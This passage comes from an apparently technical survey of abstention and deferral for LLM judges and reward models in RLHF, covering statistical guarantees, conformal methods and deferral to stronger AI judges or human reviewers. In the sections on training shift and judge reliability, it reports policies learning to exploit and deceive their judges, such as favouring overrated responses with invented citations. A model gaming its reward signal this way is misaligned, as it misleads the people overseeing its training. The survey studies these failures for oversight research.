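The risk falls as coverage rises from 60% to 80%, because the two verdicts after the error at rank 6 are correct. A developer who tolerates a 13% error rate could therefore accept eight comparisons, but not six or seven.

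Rabanser and Papernot give a formula for the last column. If a model has accuracy a when it never abstains, perfect ordering gives no errors up to coverage a, and an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. Here a is 0.7, so the best possible accuracy at 80% coverage is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. The model in the example reaches this accuracy, and falls short of the best possible only at 60% and 70% coverage.

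The area under the curve summarises it in one number. Averaging the selective risk over all ten coverage levels gives 9.6% for the example model and 6.5% for perfect ordering. The area depends on accuracy as well as ordering. A model that makes only one error in ten but assigns confidence at random has an average risk of 10%, almost the same as the example model. Subtracting the area for perfect ordering distinguishes the two models, leaving an excess of 3.1 percentage points for the example model and 9 for the random one. The area still averages over coverage levels that a developer may never use, so the curve itself is better for choosing a threshold.

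As with rescaled reward gaps, good calibration does not ensure a good ranking. A model that gave all ten verdicts a confidence of 70% would be perfectly calibrated on this sample, but its confidence could not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Conversely, a model that gave 99% to every right verdict and 98% to every wrong one would rank them perfectly but be badly overconfident. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. In the example, 19 of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.90.

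Calibration error and AUROC can favour different confidence scores. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. The judge's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.114 and an AUROC of 0.450, which is worse than chance. Averaging the judge's token probabilities over both orders of the two answers gave a higher calibration error, 0.174, but an AUROC of 0.777. The averaged probability is a much better basis for abstention, because a threshold chosen on labelled data depends only on how the scores rank the judgments.

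### From a measured error rate to a guarantee

A threshold that gives 6% errors on one labelled sample may give 8% on the next. If the developer picks the threshold at which the measured error rate just meets the target, the true rate will often exceed the target. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adapted earlier work on image classifiers to introduce a method for LLM judges that accounts for this sampling variation. Most later guarantees for LLM judges build on that method or respond to it.

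The user chooses α, the tolerated rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method finds a threshold at which accepted verdicts match the majority of human annotators at least 1 − α of the time. This probability is over random draws of the calibration set, a set of labelled comparisons used only to choose the threshold. In the main experiments, this set had 500 comparisons and δ was 0.1.

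For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted calibration comparisons, n, and the disagreements among them, k. It then computes an exact upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

upper bound = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 comparisons and 12 of the verdicts are wrong, a measured error rate of 6%. If the true rate were 9%, a sample of 200 would contain 18 errors on average, and 12 or fewer less than one time in ten. The data therefore rule out 9% at 90% confidence, and the exact upper bound is just under 9%. The threshold passes if α, the maximum allowed error rate, is 0.10 and fails if α is 0.08. With 3 errors in 50 comparisons, the measured rate is also 6%, but the bound rises to about 13%.

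A developer who tries a hundred thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes has many chances to accept one that passed by luck. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds and so widens every bound. Jung and colleagues instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lax, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can end with a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α only if the strictest such threshold passes. That happens with probability at most δ, so testing in this order needs no correction.

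The fixed order works best if errors become more common as confidence falls. In the ten-comparison example, a search that tolerated 13% errors would stop at 60% coverage and never reach the acceptable threshold at 80%. The search also needs enough accepted comparisons to begin. Even with no errors, certifying a 10% limit at 90% confidence takes at least 22 accepted comparisons, a 5% limit takes 45, and a 1% limit takes 230.

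### Simulated annotators and the cascade

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leads to low coverage. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities and stated confidence both overestimated its agreement with people. Their alternative, simulated annotators, prompts the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator. It then averages the probabilities for each response and takes the higher average as the confidence. If the five runs give response A probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, the judge prefers A with a confidence of 0.71.

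On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between answers to instructions, the method reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. The method's name may overstate how much it learns about individual annotators. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705, so most of the gain on this dataset came from averaging over varied prompts. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts, the annotators' real choices mattered more for ranking. The AUROC was 0.731 with token probabilities, 0.734 with random choices and 0.755 with real ones.

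The cascade starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one only if the cheap judge abstains. In the main experiments the order was Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, and cases on which all three abstained received no verdict. The method calibrates each judge on the comparisons that the earlier judges left undecided. If every judge keeps its disagreement rate below α, so does the cascade, because its rate is a weighted average of theirs. Each judge adds another chance of failure, so the method divides δ by the number of judges, leaving about 0.033 for each of the three. At that level, 12 errors in 200 give an upper bound of about 10% instead of just under 9%.

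### What the guarantee achieved

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on TL;DR with a target of 90% agreement. They randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and counted how often agreement on the test set reached the target.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
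| Cascade, accepting confidence of at least 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the measured error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 fails because the judges' confidence is not well calibrated. Setting the threshold by the measured error rate fails about half the time, as expected when the measured rate is right at the limit. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the guaranteed 90%, and its coverage was only two percentage points lower than that of the measured-error method. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo made 56.5% of the cascade's verdicts.

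However, the cascade left 44.3% of comparisons undecided, and its relative cost depends on the baseline. On Chatbot Arena, a set of conversations between users and chatbots, a cascade with five simulated annotators covered 63.2% of comparisons at a target of 85%, but cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4 and still covered 60.9%, so a developer on a limited budget would lose little coverage by using one.

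The researchers also collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer where the cascade abstained, and 90.2% did where it gave a verdict. The comparisons it abstained on were therefore more ambiguous, but most still had a clear majority, so a better judge could probably decide many of them.

### Learned confidence rankings

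Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested the method on more datasets and with newer judges. They found that agreement with people sometimes did not rise with the confidence of simulated annotators. To address this, they train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. The network is trained on pairs of verdicts, one right and one wrong, and learns to score the right one higher by a margin. A wide margin separates the two more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts the margin.

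The learned score ranked verdicts better than simulated annotators did. With Llama3-70B as judge on AlpacaEval, its AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.616 for simulated annotators. The table shows how often a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B met a target of 85% agreement under a guarantee of success in 90% of runs. HH-RLHF is a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

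| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% |

A second cascade, starting with Mistral-7B, stayed below 90% on all four datasets with either method. The learned score therefore helps but doesn't restore the guarantee.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to poorly ranked confidence scores, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Testing thresholds in a fixed order keeps the risk of a false pass below δ even when the ranking is poor, so bad ranking should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. The calibration and test sets were random splits of the same data, so a shift in the data is not an obvious cause either. Some runs may have missed the target by chance in the test set, and runs in which no threshold passed may have counted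 as failures. A developer should check the success rate on held-out data before relying on the theorem.

The learned score also needs far more computation. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that requires 155 prompts per comparison, compared with five for simulated annotators. The network also needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset.

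### Conformal guarantees

Other guarantees come from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of just one. For each label, it measures how strange the case would look if that label were true, and compares the result with earlier labelled cases. It drops the label if no more than a share ε of the cases look at least as strange. The remaining set contains the true label with probability 1 − ε.

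When there are only two labels, A and B, the set can contain either one, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into an abstention rule by accepting only sets with a single label. They treat a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty one always is, so

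error rate of accepted verdicts = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

Suppose ε is 10%, with 2% of the sets empty and 60% containing one label. The sets contain the truth in 90% of all cases, but many of those sets contain both labels and so don't identify the better response. Empty sets account for 2 points of the 10% error, which leaves 8 points for the single-label sets. The accepted verdicts are therefore wrong 0.08/0.60, or 13.3%, of the time. A developer who took 1 − ε for their accuracy would underestimate their error rate by a quarter.

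*SCOPE* limits the error rate of accepted verdicts directly. With a limit of 10%, each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set adds 0.1 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method chooses the lowest threshold at which the total is at least 1. A threshold that accepts twelve wrong verdicts therefore needs at least 130 accepted comparisons to qualify. Under the binomial bound at 90% confidence, it would need about 175.

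*SCOPE* can accept more because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate below the limit on average over possible calibration sets, but the error rate at the threshold from any one set may exceed the limit. In experiments with a 10% limit, the average error rate on each of three benchmarks was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many single runs probably went over. A developer who calibrates once and then trains a policy on the results has more use for a guarantee about that particular threshold, which Jung and colleagues offer.

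Coverage on MT-Bench ranged from 24.6% for a 7-billion-parameter judge to 54.3% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Coverage would probably be lower in RLHF, because Badshah and colleagues left out comparisons that people had called ties, and two samples from the same policy are often about equally good. On Auto-J, a benchmark that includes ties, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people only 63.2% of the time. Their cascade covered 42.6% of comparisons at a target of 80% agreement.

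### Searching for evidence and choosing among several candidates

A judge that lacks a fact can look it up before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is below one threshold, the judge reads web search results and tries again. It abstains only if its new confidence is below a second threshold. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, with an error limit of 20%, a 14-billion-parameter judge settled about 45% of cases without searching.

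The binomial bound applies to any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the standard version of the method searches many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. The researchers therefore also report a version with the Bonferroni correction. With 100 candidates for each threshold, there are 10,000 pairs, and certifying a 10% error limit takes 110 accepted cases with no errors, instead of the 22 needed without the correction.

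Training often requires choosing the best of several responses, not just the better of two. With more candidates, the judge's probability is spread more thinly, and its confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether its top choice is right. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the decision into two steps. They first find how many of the judge's top-ranked candidates to keep so that, in say 90% of calibration cases, the kept set includes the response people preferred. The judge then picks one of the kept candidates, or abstains if that candidate's lead over the others is below a threshold chosen by the binomial bound.

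If the shortlist contains the preferred response 90% of the time and the choice from it is right 90% of the time, overall agreement is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With ten candidate summaries from TL;DR and GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the two-step method covered 70% of cases and met the 81% target in 96.8% of runs. A one-step method with the same type of score covered 56% and met the target in 76.4%.

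Multiplying the two rates also requires assuming that the shortlist is at least as reliable on the cases the judge accepts as on the rest. This is because the 90% for the shortlist is an average over all cases, but the final guarantee covers only accepted cases. Li and colleagues found the assumption approximately true in their data but did not prove it in general.

### How training breaks the guarantee

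All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. RLHF violates this assumption because it is meant to change the responses that the policy produces.

Suppose a preference model's accepted verdicts are wrong 5% of the time on familiar responses and 30% of the time on a new type, such as confident answers with invented citations. At calibration, the new type makes up 2% of accepted cases. Selective risk is then

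0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%

If training raises the share of the new type to 20%, selective risk becomes

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 10%

The threshold and the preference model's accuracy on each type haven't changed. Coverage may not change either, in which case the abstention rate won't show the rise in errors. A guarantee of at most 9% errors would have failed as soon as the new type made up more than 16% of accepted cases.

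A small scoring error is enough to cause such a shift. Suppose the preference model accepts both types equally often but scores every response of the new type slightly too high. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of a favoured type by e^(advantage/β), where the advantage is the extra reward that type receives. Raising the new type's share from 2% to 20% multiplies its odds by about 12, which takes an advantage of only 0.25 when β = 0.1. That advantage corresponds to a 56% preference in the Bradley–Terry formula. The shift can add as little as 0.30 to the KL divergence, so the policy can stay close to the reference policy overall.

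Jung and colleagues tested their method on outputs from unfamiliar models by randomly dividing the chatbots in Chatbot Arena into two groups, calibrating on comparisons from one group and testing on the other. The cascade met its 85% target in 91.0% of runs, and coverage was 55.4%, down from 63.2% without the shift. This is good evidence that the method can handle ordinary differences between models, but much weaker evidence about RLHF, because nobody had trained those chatbots to score well with the judges in the cascade, and two random groups of chatbots are likely to make similar kinds of mistakes. Badshah and colleagues list strategic behaviour by models among the things that could weaken their own guarantee.

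### Recalibration and its cost

The most direct remedy is to sample new comparisons from the current policy, have people label them and choose the threshold again. Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $15 an hour. At that rate, if three annotators each spend three minutes per comparison on 500 comparisons, one recalibration takes 75 hours and costs $1,125. That is affordable for ordinary conversation, but recalibration would cost much more for mathematical proofs or medical advice, which need expert annotators.

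Repeated recalibration also weakens the overall guarantee. If each of 20 recalibrations has a 10% chance of failing, the developer should expect up to two failures during training. To keep the chance of any failure below 10%, each recalibration can have a failure probability δ of only 0.005. At that δ, 12 errors in 200 comparisons give an upper bound on the error rate of just under 12%, so the developer needs more labels or has to accept lower coverage. The guarantee for each new threshold also applies only to the policy that produced the comparisons, so it lapses as training changes the policy.

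Reweighting the old labels takes less work than collecting new ones. For shifts in the data, Rabanser and Papernot recommend importance weighting, which gives more weight to cases that have become more common. In the example above, each calibration case of the new type would get a weight of 10 and each familiar one a weight of about 0.82. But only 4 of 200 accepted calibration cases would be of the new type, and the estimate would depend heavily on them. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 200 weighted cases provide about as much information as 75 unweighted ones. If the calibration set contains no cases of the new type, the error rate on that type cannot be estimated by reweighting.

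Even with fresh labels, a single threshold may handle the shift poorly. If the preference model assigns high confidence to its errors on the new type, a stricter threshold mostly removes correct verdicts on familiar responses. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a form of conformal prediction that calibrates separately within each category, so the guarantee on its prediction sets holds for each one. A developer could do the same with the binomial bound and abstain more often on the new type alone. Each category would then need its own labelled cases, including at least 22 accepted ones for a 10% limit even if the model makes no errors. The developer would also have to identify the new type before measuring its errors separately.

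## Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger AI judge

People cannot decide every comparison on which a preference model abstains, because training produces comparisons too quickly. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu and colleagues trained a policy on 19,456 prompts. They sampled four responses to each prompt and compared every pair, for a total of 116,736 comparisons. At three minutes per comparison, one person would need about 5,800 hours to judge them all. If the preference model abstained on 9% of the pairs, that person would still need more than 500 hours, and the training algorithm needs the results for each batch before it can update the policy.

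A strong LLM judge is much faster than a person but much slower than a preference model. A preference model outputs one number, while a reasoning judge often writes more than a thousand tokens before its verdict. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 through a service that accepted 200 requests a minute. At that rate, judging all 116,736 comparisons would take at least 9.7 hours, and judging 9% of them would take at least 53 minutes.

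Cost depends on the size of the run. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a price of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6. At that price, judging this whole run would cost about $1,400, which many developers could pay. But *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, puts the number of calls in a reinforcement learning run in the millions and describes frontier judges as unaffordable at that scale. Hosting a judge is expensive too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had reasoning judges score every response and needed as many machines for the judge as for training the policy.

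### Measuring distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues' preference model reads a prompt and two responses together and directly outputs the difference between their rewards. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as inputs get farther from the data used to fit it. The design, called SNGP, comes from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). It needs one model and one pass per input, whereas an ensemble needs several of each.

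The language model first turns the pair into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A fixed random transformation converts this vector into 4,096 cosine features, written φ, and a trained set of weights combines them into a raw gap g. After training, one more pass over the data computes a covariance matrix Σ from

Σ⁻¹ = 0.001 × I + sum over training pairs of p(1 − p) φφᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and p is the predicted probability for each training pair. As in the Laplace approximation, every training pair adds curvature in the direction of its own features. For a new pair, the model computes

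u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀΣφ)

reward gap = g / u

The term φᵀΣφ is the variance of the raw gap. It is small where the training data are dense, so the uncertainty u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for novel ones. When u exceeds a threshold, the preference model abstains and the pair goes to the judge. A threshold of 1.30 corresponds to a variance of 0.069, which is about what the model would have if the training data held 58 copies of the new pair, each with a predicted probability of 50%, and nothing else like it. Dividing the raw gap by u also makes the prediction less confident. At u = 1.3, a raw gap of 2.0 shrinks to 1.54, and the probability falls from 88% to 82%.

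This rule differs from Chow's because u does not depend on the size of the new pair's gap. If two ordinary poems have a gap of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 1.15, the abstention band would reject the pair, but Xu and colleagues' SNGP model keeps it and scores the poems as about equal. If the model prefers an unfamiliar proof by a gap of 2.1, with an uncertainty of 1.4, the band would accept that verdict at an abstention cost of 0.2, but the SNGP model sends the pair to the judge. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because a stronger judge helps with unfamiliar pairs but not with ambiguous ones. The drawback is that the preference model keeps a pair that resembles its training data even when the small gap comes from the model's own weakness.

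Like the Laplace approximation, this calculation misses an input's novelty when the language model represents it much like familiar inputs. SNGP reduces this risk by limiting the network's weights, which makes very different inputs less likely to get similar vectors. However, Xu and colleagues apply the limit only in the last block of the language model. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but notes that it misses the uncertainty revealed when separately trained networks reach different solutions.

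### From verdicts to policy updates

The judge receives the prompt, both responses and six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. It can prefer the first response, prefer the second, or call a tie, which the instructions allow only if it cannot tell the two apart. The training code converts these verdicts into reward gaps of 2, −2 and 0, so a verdict for either response counts as an 88% preference for that response.

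To get from pairs to a signal for each response, Xu and colleagues use RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The difference is the response's advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones. With K responses, the advantage of response i is

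advantage(i) = [sum over the other responses j of (r(i) − r(j))] / (K − 1)

Only reward gaps appear in this formula, so each one can come from either the preference model or the judge.

A single verdict from the judge can change an update considerably. Suppose the preference model gives response A gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and −0.5 against B, C and D. A's advantage is the average of these, 0.43. If the model abstains on A against D and the judge prefers A, the −0.5 becomes 2, which raises A's advantage to 1.27 and lowers D's by 0.83.

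The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has an LLM judge compare every pair in a group, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n responses. Four responses need six comparisons per prompt, and sixteen would need 120.

### How well uncertainty finds errors

Xu and colleagues trained the preference model on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of 7,118 human comparisons, of which they held out 352 for validation. Both the preference model and the policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the Gaussian-process layer reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

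They then tested deferral on the 11,943 pairs in RM-Bench. As a baseline, they sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

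By deferring 44.1% of pairs, the system gained 13.9 of the 20.1 points that separate the preference model from the judge, a net gain of roughly 32 correct verdicts per hundred deferred pairs. The judge would have added only about 11 per hundred on the pairs that the preference model kept, so errors that the judge could correct were about three times as common among the uncertain pairs.

Most of the improvement came in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and in code, where it rose from 54.2% to 78.3%. On safety it rose by only 1.5 points, from 91.2%. On the hard pairs, where style favours the worse response, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.3%, well short of the judge's 78.9%. Style misled the preference model on many pairs that it did not send to the judge.

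Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. With 44.1% of pairs sent to the judge, the whole evaluation took 3,007 seconds when those pairs were uncertain and 2,615 when they were random. Random deferral could use the extra time to judge more pairs. Based on interpolation between the measured points, it would reach about 78.5% accuracy in 3,007 seconds, which would reduce the lead of uncertainty-based deferral from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

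Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Xu and colleagues did not test deferring the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which works with any preference model and doesn't need a Gaussian process. The experiment shows that u helps find correctable errors, but it doesn't show that novelty is a better signal than a small gap.

### Smaller gains in the trained policies

The table shows results for policies trained with each kind of deferral. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often an LLM judge prefers the policy's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval figure adjusts for answer length. On MT-Bench, an LLM judge rates answers from 1 to 10.

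| Deferral during training | Pairs deferred | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty, threshold 1.35 | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty, threshold 1.30 | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| By uncertainty, threshold 1.20 | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
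| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Deferral by uncertainty beat random deferral in eight of the nine comparisons, but the margins were small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points in each direction, and the largest gain over no deferral is 1.7 points. Two of the three policies trained with random deferral did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained without a judge, even though the judge is much more accurate than the preference model on reward benchmarks. Noise between training runs could explain this, but the paper reports no repeated runs to measure it. All three benchmarks also use LLM judges, so a policy could score higher by learning what such judges rate highly.

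The gains were small partly because the preference model rarely abstained on the policy's responses. At a threshold of 1.30, it deferred 44.1% of the pairs in RM-Bench but only 9.0% of the pairs sampled from the policy. RM-Bench was designed to exaggerate misleading differences in style, and four samples from one policy are probably closer to ordinary training data. Even on RM-Bench, deferring 10.7% of pairs raised accuracy by only 3.6 points, so a large effect on the policy would have been surprising.

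In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give another reason for modest expectations. They trained policies with online direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning step, and chose which pairs to label by uncertainty, using the policy's entropy and reward margins. Win rates were about the same as with randomly chosen pairs, and selection made each cycle about 20 times slower. Xu and colleagues train on every pair and choose only which judge labels it, so the result doesn't apply directly to their method. But it suggests that a policy's own samples are informative enough that careful selection adds little.

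Xu and colleagues report only the total number of judge calls in each run. Their appendix estimates 92, 138 or 276 calls per batch of 1,536 comparisons, but these figures are the batch size multiplied by the approximate share of pairs deferred over the whole run. A run that began by deferring 4% of pairs and ended at 14% could produce the same total as one that stayed at 9%. The study therefore doesn't show whether the policy moved towards or away from the abstention region as it learned. The preference model stayed fixed throughout, and Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judged pairs to its training data as an extension.

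### When the judge is wrong

The method assumes that the judge's verdicts are reliable, but DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about a fifth of RM-Bench's hard pairs. Every verdict enters training with the same gap of 2, whether it is right or wrong and whether the preference is narrow or obvious. On the chat questions in RewardBench, deferring 42.5% of all pairs to the judge gave 98.3% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the judge alone, so the preference model must have been right on some pairs that the judge got wrong.

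The system doesn't measure the judge's uncertainty. A developer could have the judge compare each pair in both orders, as Badshah and colleagues do, and if the verdict reverses, treat the pair as a tie or pass it on again. Xu and colleagues propose a hierarchy that accounts for the judge's uncertainty, and suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people. Their thresholds don't guarantee agreement with people, unlike those in Jung and colleagues' cascade.

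The assumption that the stronger judge is reliable is harder to defend when a policy is optimised against it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also deceived stronger LLM judges. The judges used in training scored every response, so a policy whose judge sees only 9% of comparisons has less opportunity to learn this. However, the judge's mistakes would still be concentrated on unfamiliar responses.

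### Later designs

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both judges in one model. The model first gives an immediate verdict, and writes out its reasoning only if two measures of confidence are low. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one. The combined system scored 87.9% on RM-Bench, against 81.9% for Xu and colleagues' method, but it started from a different base model and used more training data.

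Wu and colleagues report that their rule caught 95.8% of the errors that reasoning could correct. But it sent 61% of all cases to the slow reasoning mode, and choosing the same number of cases at random would have caught about 61% of those errors. The average time per case fell by only 27%, to 19 seconds. In a separate comparison of the two modes, the fast verdict was right and the slow one wrong in about 6% of cases. *CAMEL* (2026), a similar design, scored 74.8% on RM-Bench with immediate verdicts, 81.9% with reasoning on uncertain cases and 84.2% with reasoning on all cases.

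Li, Miao and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without any text and costs 277 times less than GPT-6. They sent a pair to GPT-6 when JEV's confidence fell below a threshold. On 1,610 pairs, this combination sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder workloads, it had to send 74% of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy, which saved only a quarter of the cost. Misleading style again caused errors. Among the verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong on the easy pairs in RM-Bench and 7.9% on the hard ones. The study evaluated judges and did not train a policy.

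A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap and strong judges were often wrong on the same cases, so combining them saved money but hardly improved on the best single judge. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning substantially improved judgments of mathematics and code but helped little, or even hurt, on simpler evaluations. They choose between a reasoning and a non-reasoning judge under a fixed budget, allowing for shifts in the data.

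Other researchers avoid using the expensive judge. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes a method that picks one of several reward models for each pair and keeps updating its choices during training. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) analyse methods that lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. Lowering the reward needs no second judge, but it also penalises good responses that are unusual, which a competent judge could recognise as good.

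*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) makes the judge itself fast. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, writes no text and outputs the probability that a mathematical answer is correct, which serves as the reward. Training a small policy with this reward raised its accuracy on a standard set of problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when training used the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked calibration on 25,600 of the policy's own responses during training, which Xu and colleagues did not do. The average calibration error was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same language model. However, when they trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, and only 17% were.

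## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

A stronger AI judge can settle many of the comparisons on which a reward model abstains, but the two may make some of the same mistakes. Human reviewers are slower and, on many tasks, less accurate on average, but they tend to make different mistakes. The decision to send a case to a person should depend on how likely that person is to get it wrong. Chow's rule doesn't account for this likelihood because it assigns the same penalty to every abstention.

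### The deferral condition

Let m be the chance that the reward model's verdict on a case is wrong, h the chance that the reviewer's verdict is wrong, and c the price of the review as a fraction of the cost of an error. Keeping the case has an expected loss of m, and deferring it has an expected loss of h + c. Deferral is therefore the better choice when

m − h > c

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the condition for the case with no review cost, where the system with the fewest errors defers wherever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. They add that the analysis easily extends to include a review cost, which may vary from case to case. The name "learning to defer" comes from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), who show in *Predict Responsibly* that the ordinary reject option is the special case in which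 the next decision-maker does equally well on every case. For example, if a reviewer errs on 10% of every kind of comparison and a review costs 0.05, the condition reduces to Chow's rule with a cost of 0.15.

Real reviewers are better at some comparisons than others. Suppose a review costs 0.05 and the error rates are as follows.

| Comparison | Reward model's error | Reviewer's error | Difference | Defer? |
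|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good poems | 50% | 50% | 0 | No |
| Unfamiliar proof, untrained reviewer | 40% | 45% | −5 points | No |
| Unfamiliar proof, specialist reviewer | 40% | 10% | 30 points | Yes |
| Answer with a fact that a search can check | 20% | 5% | 15 points | Yes |

A reward model that abstains on its most uncertain cases would send the poems to reviewers first and the factual answer last. Reviewing the poems achieves nothing, and sending the proof to an untrained reviewer makes errors more likely. The most uncertain cases are therefore not the same as the cases a reviewer would improve most, because those also depend on what the reviewer knows.

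Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma but is often wrong about the unpigmented kind. An ordinary reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising unpigmented melanoma, the model should decide them itself. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should defer even when it is only slightly unsure. Deferral can also help when the model is highly confident, because the doctor can order further tests, just as a reviewer can look up a citation that a reward model can't check.

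### Training a model to defer

The direct way to apply the condition is to estimate both error rates and compare them. This requires cases that have both a reliable answer and an ordinary reviewer's verdict. For preferences, the reliable answer might be the majority vote of a large panel, and the reviewer's error rate would be how often one person disagrees with that majority.

Mozannar and Sontag instead train the classifier and the deferral rule together. They add one output to the classifier, for deferral, and the outputs are positive shares that sum to 1. The loss on each training case is

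−log(share of the correct answer) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of deferral)

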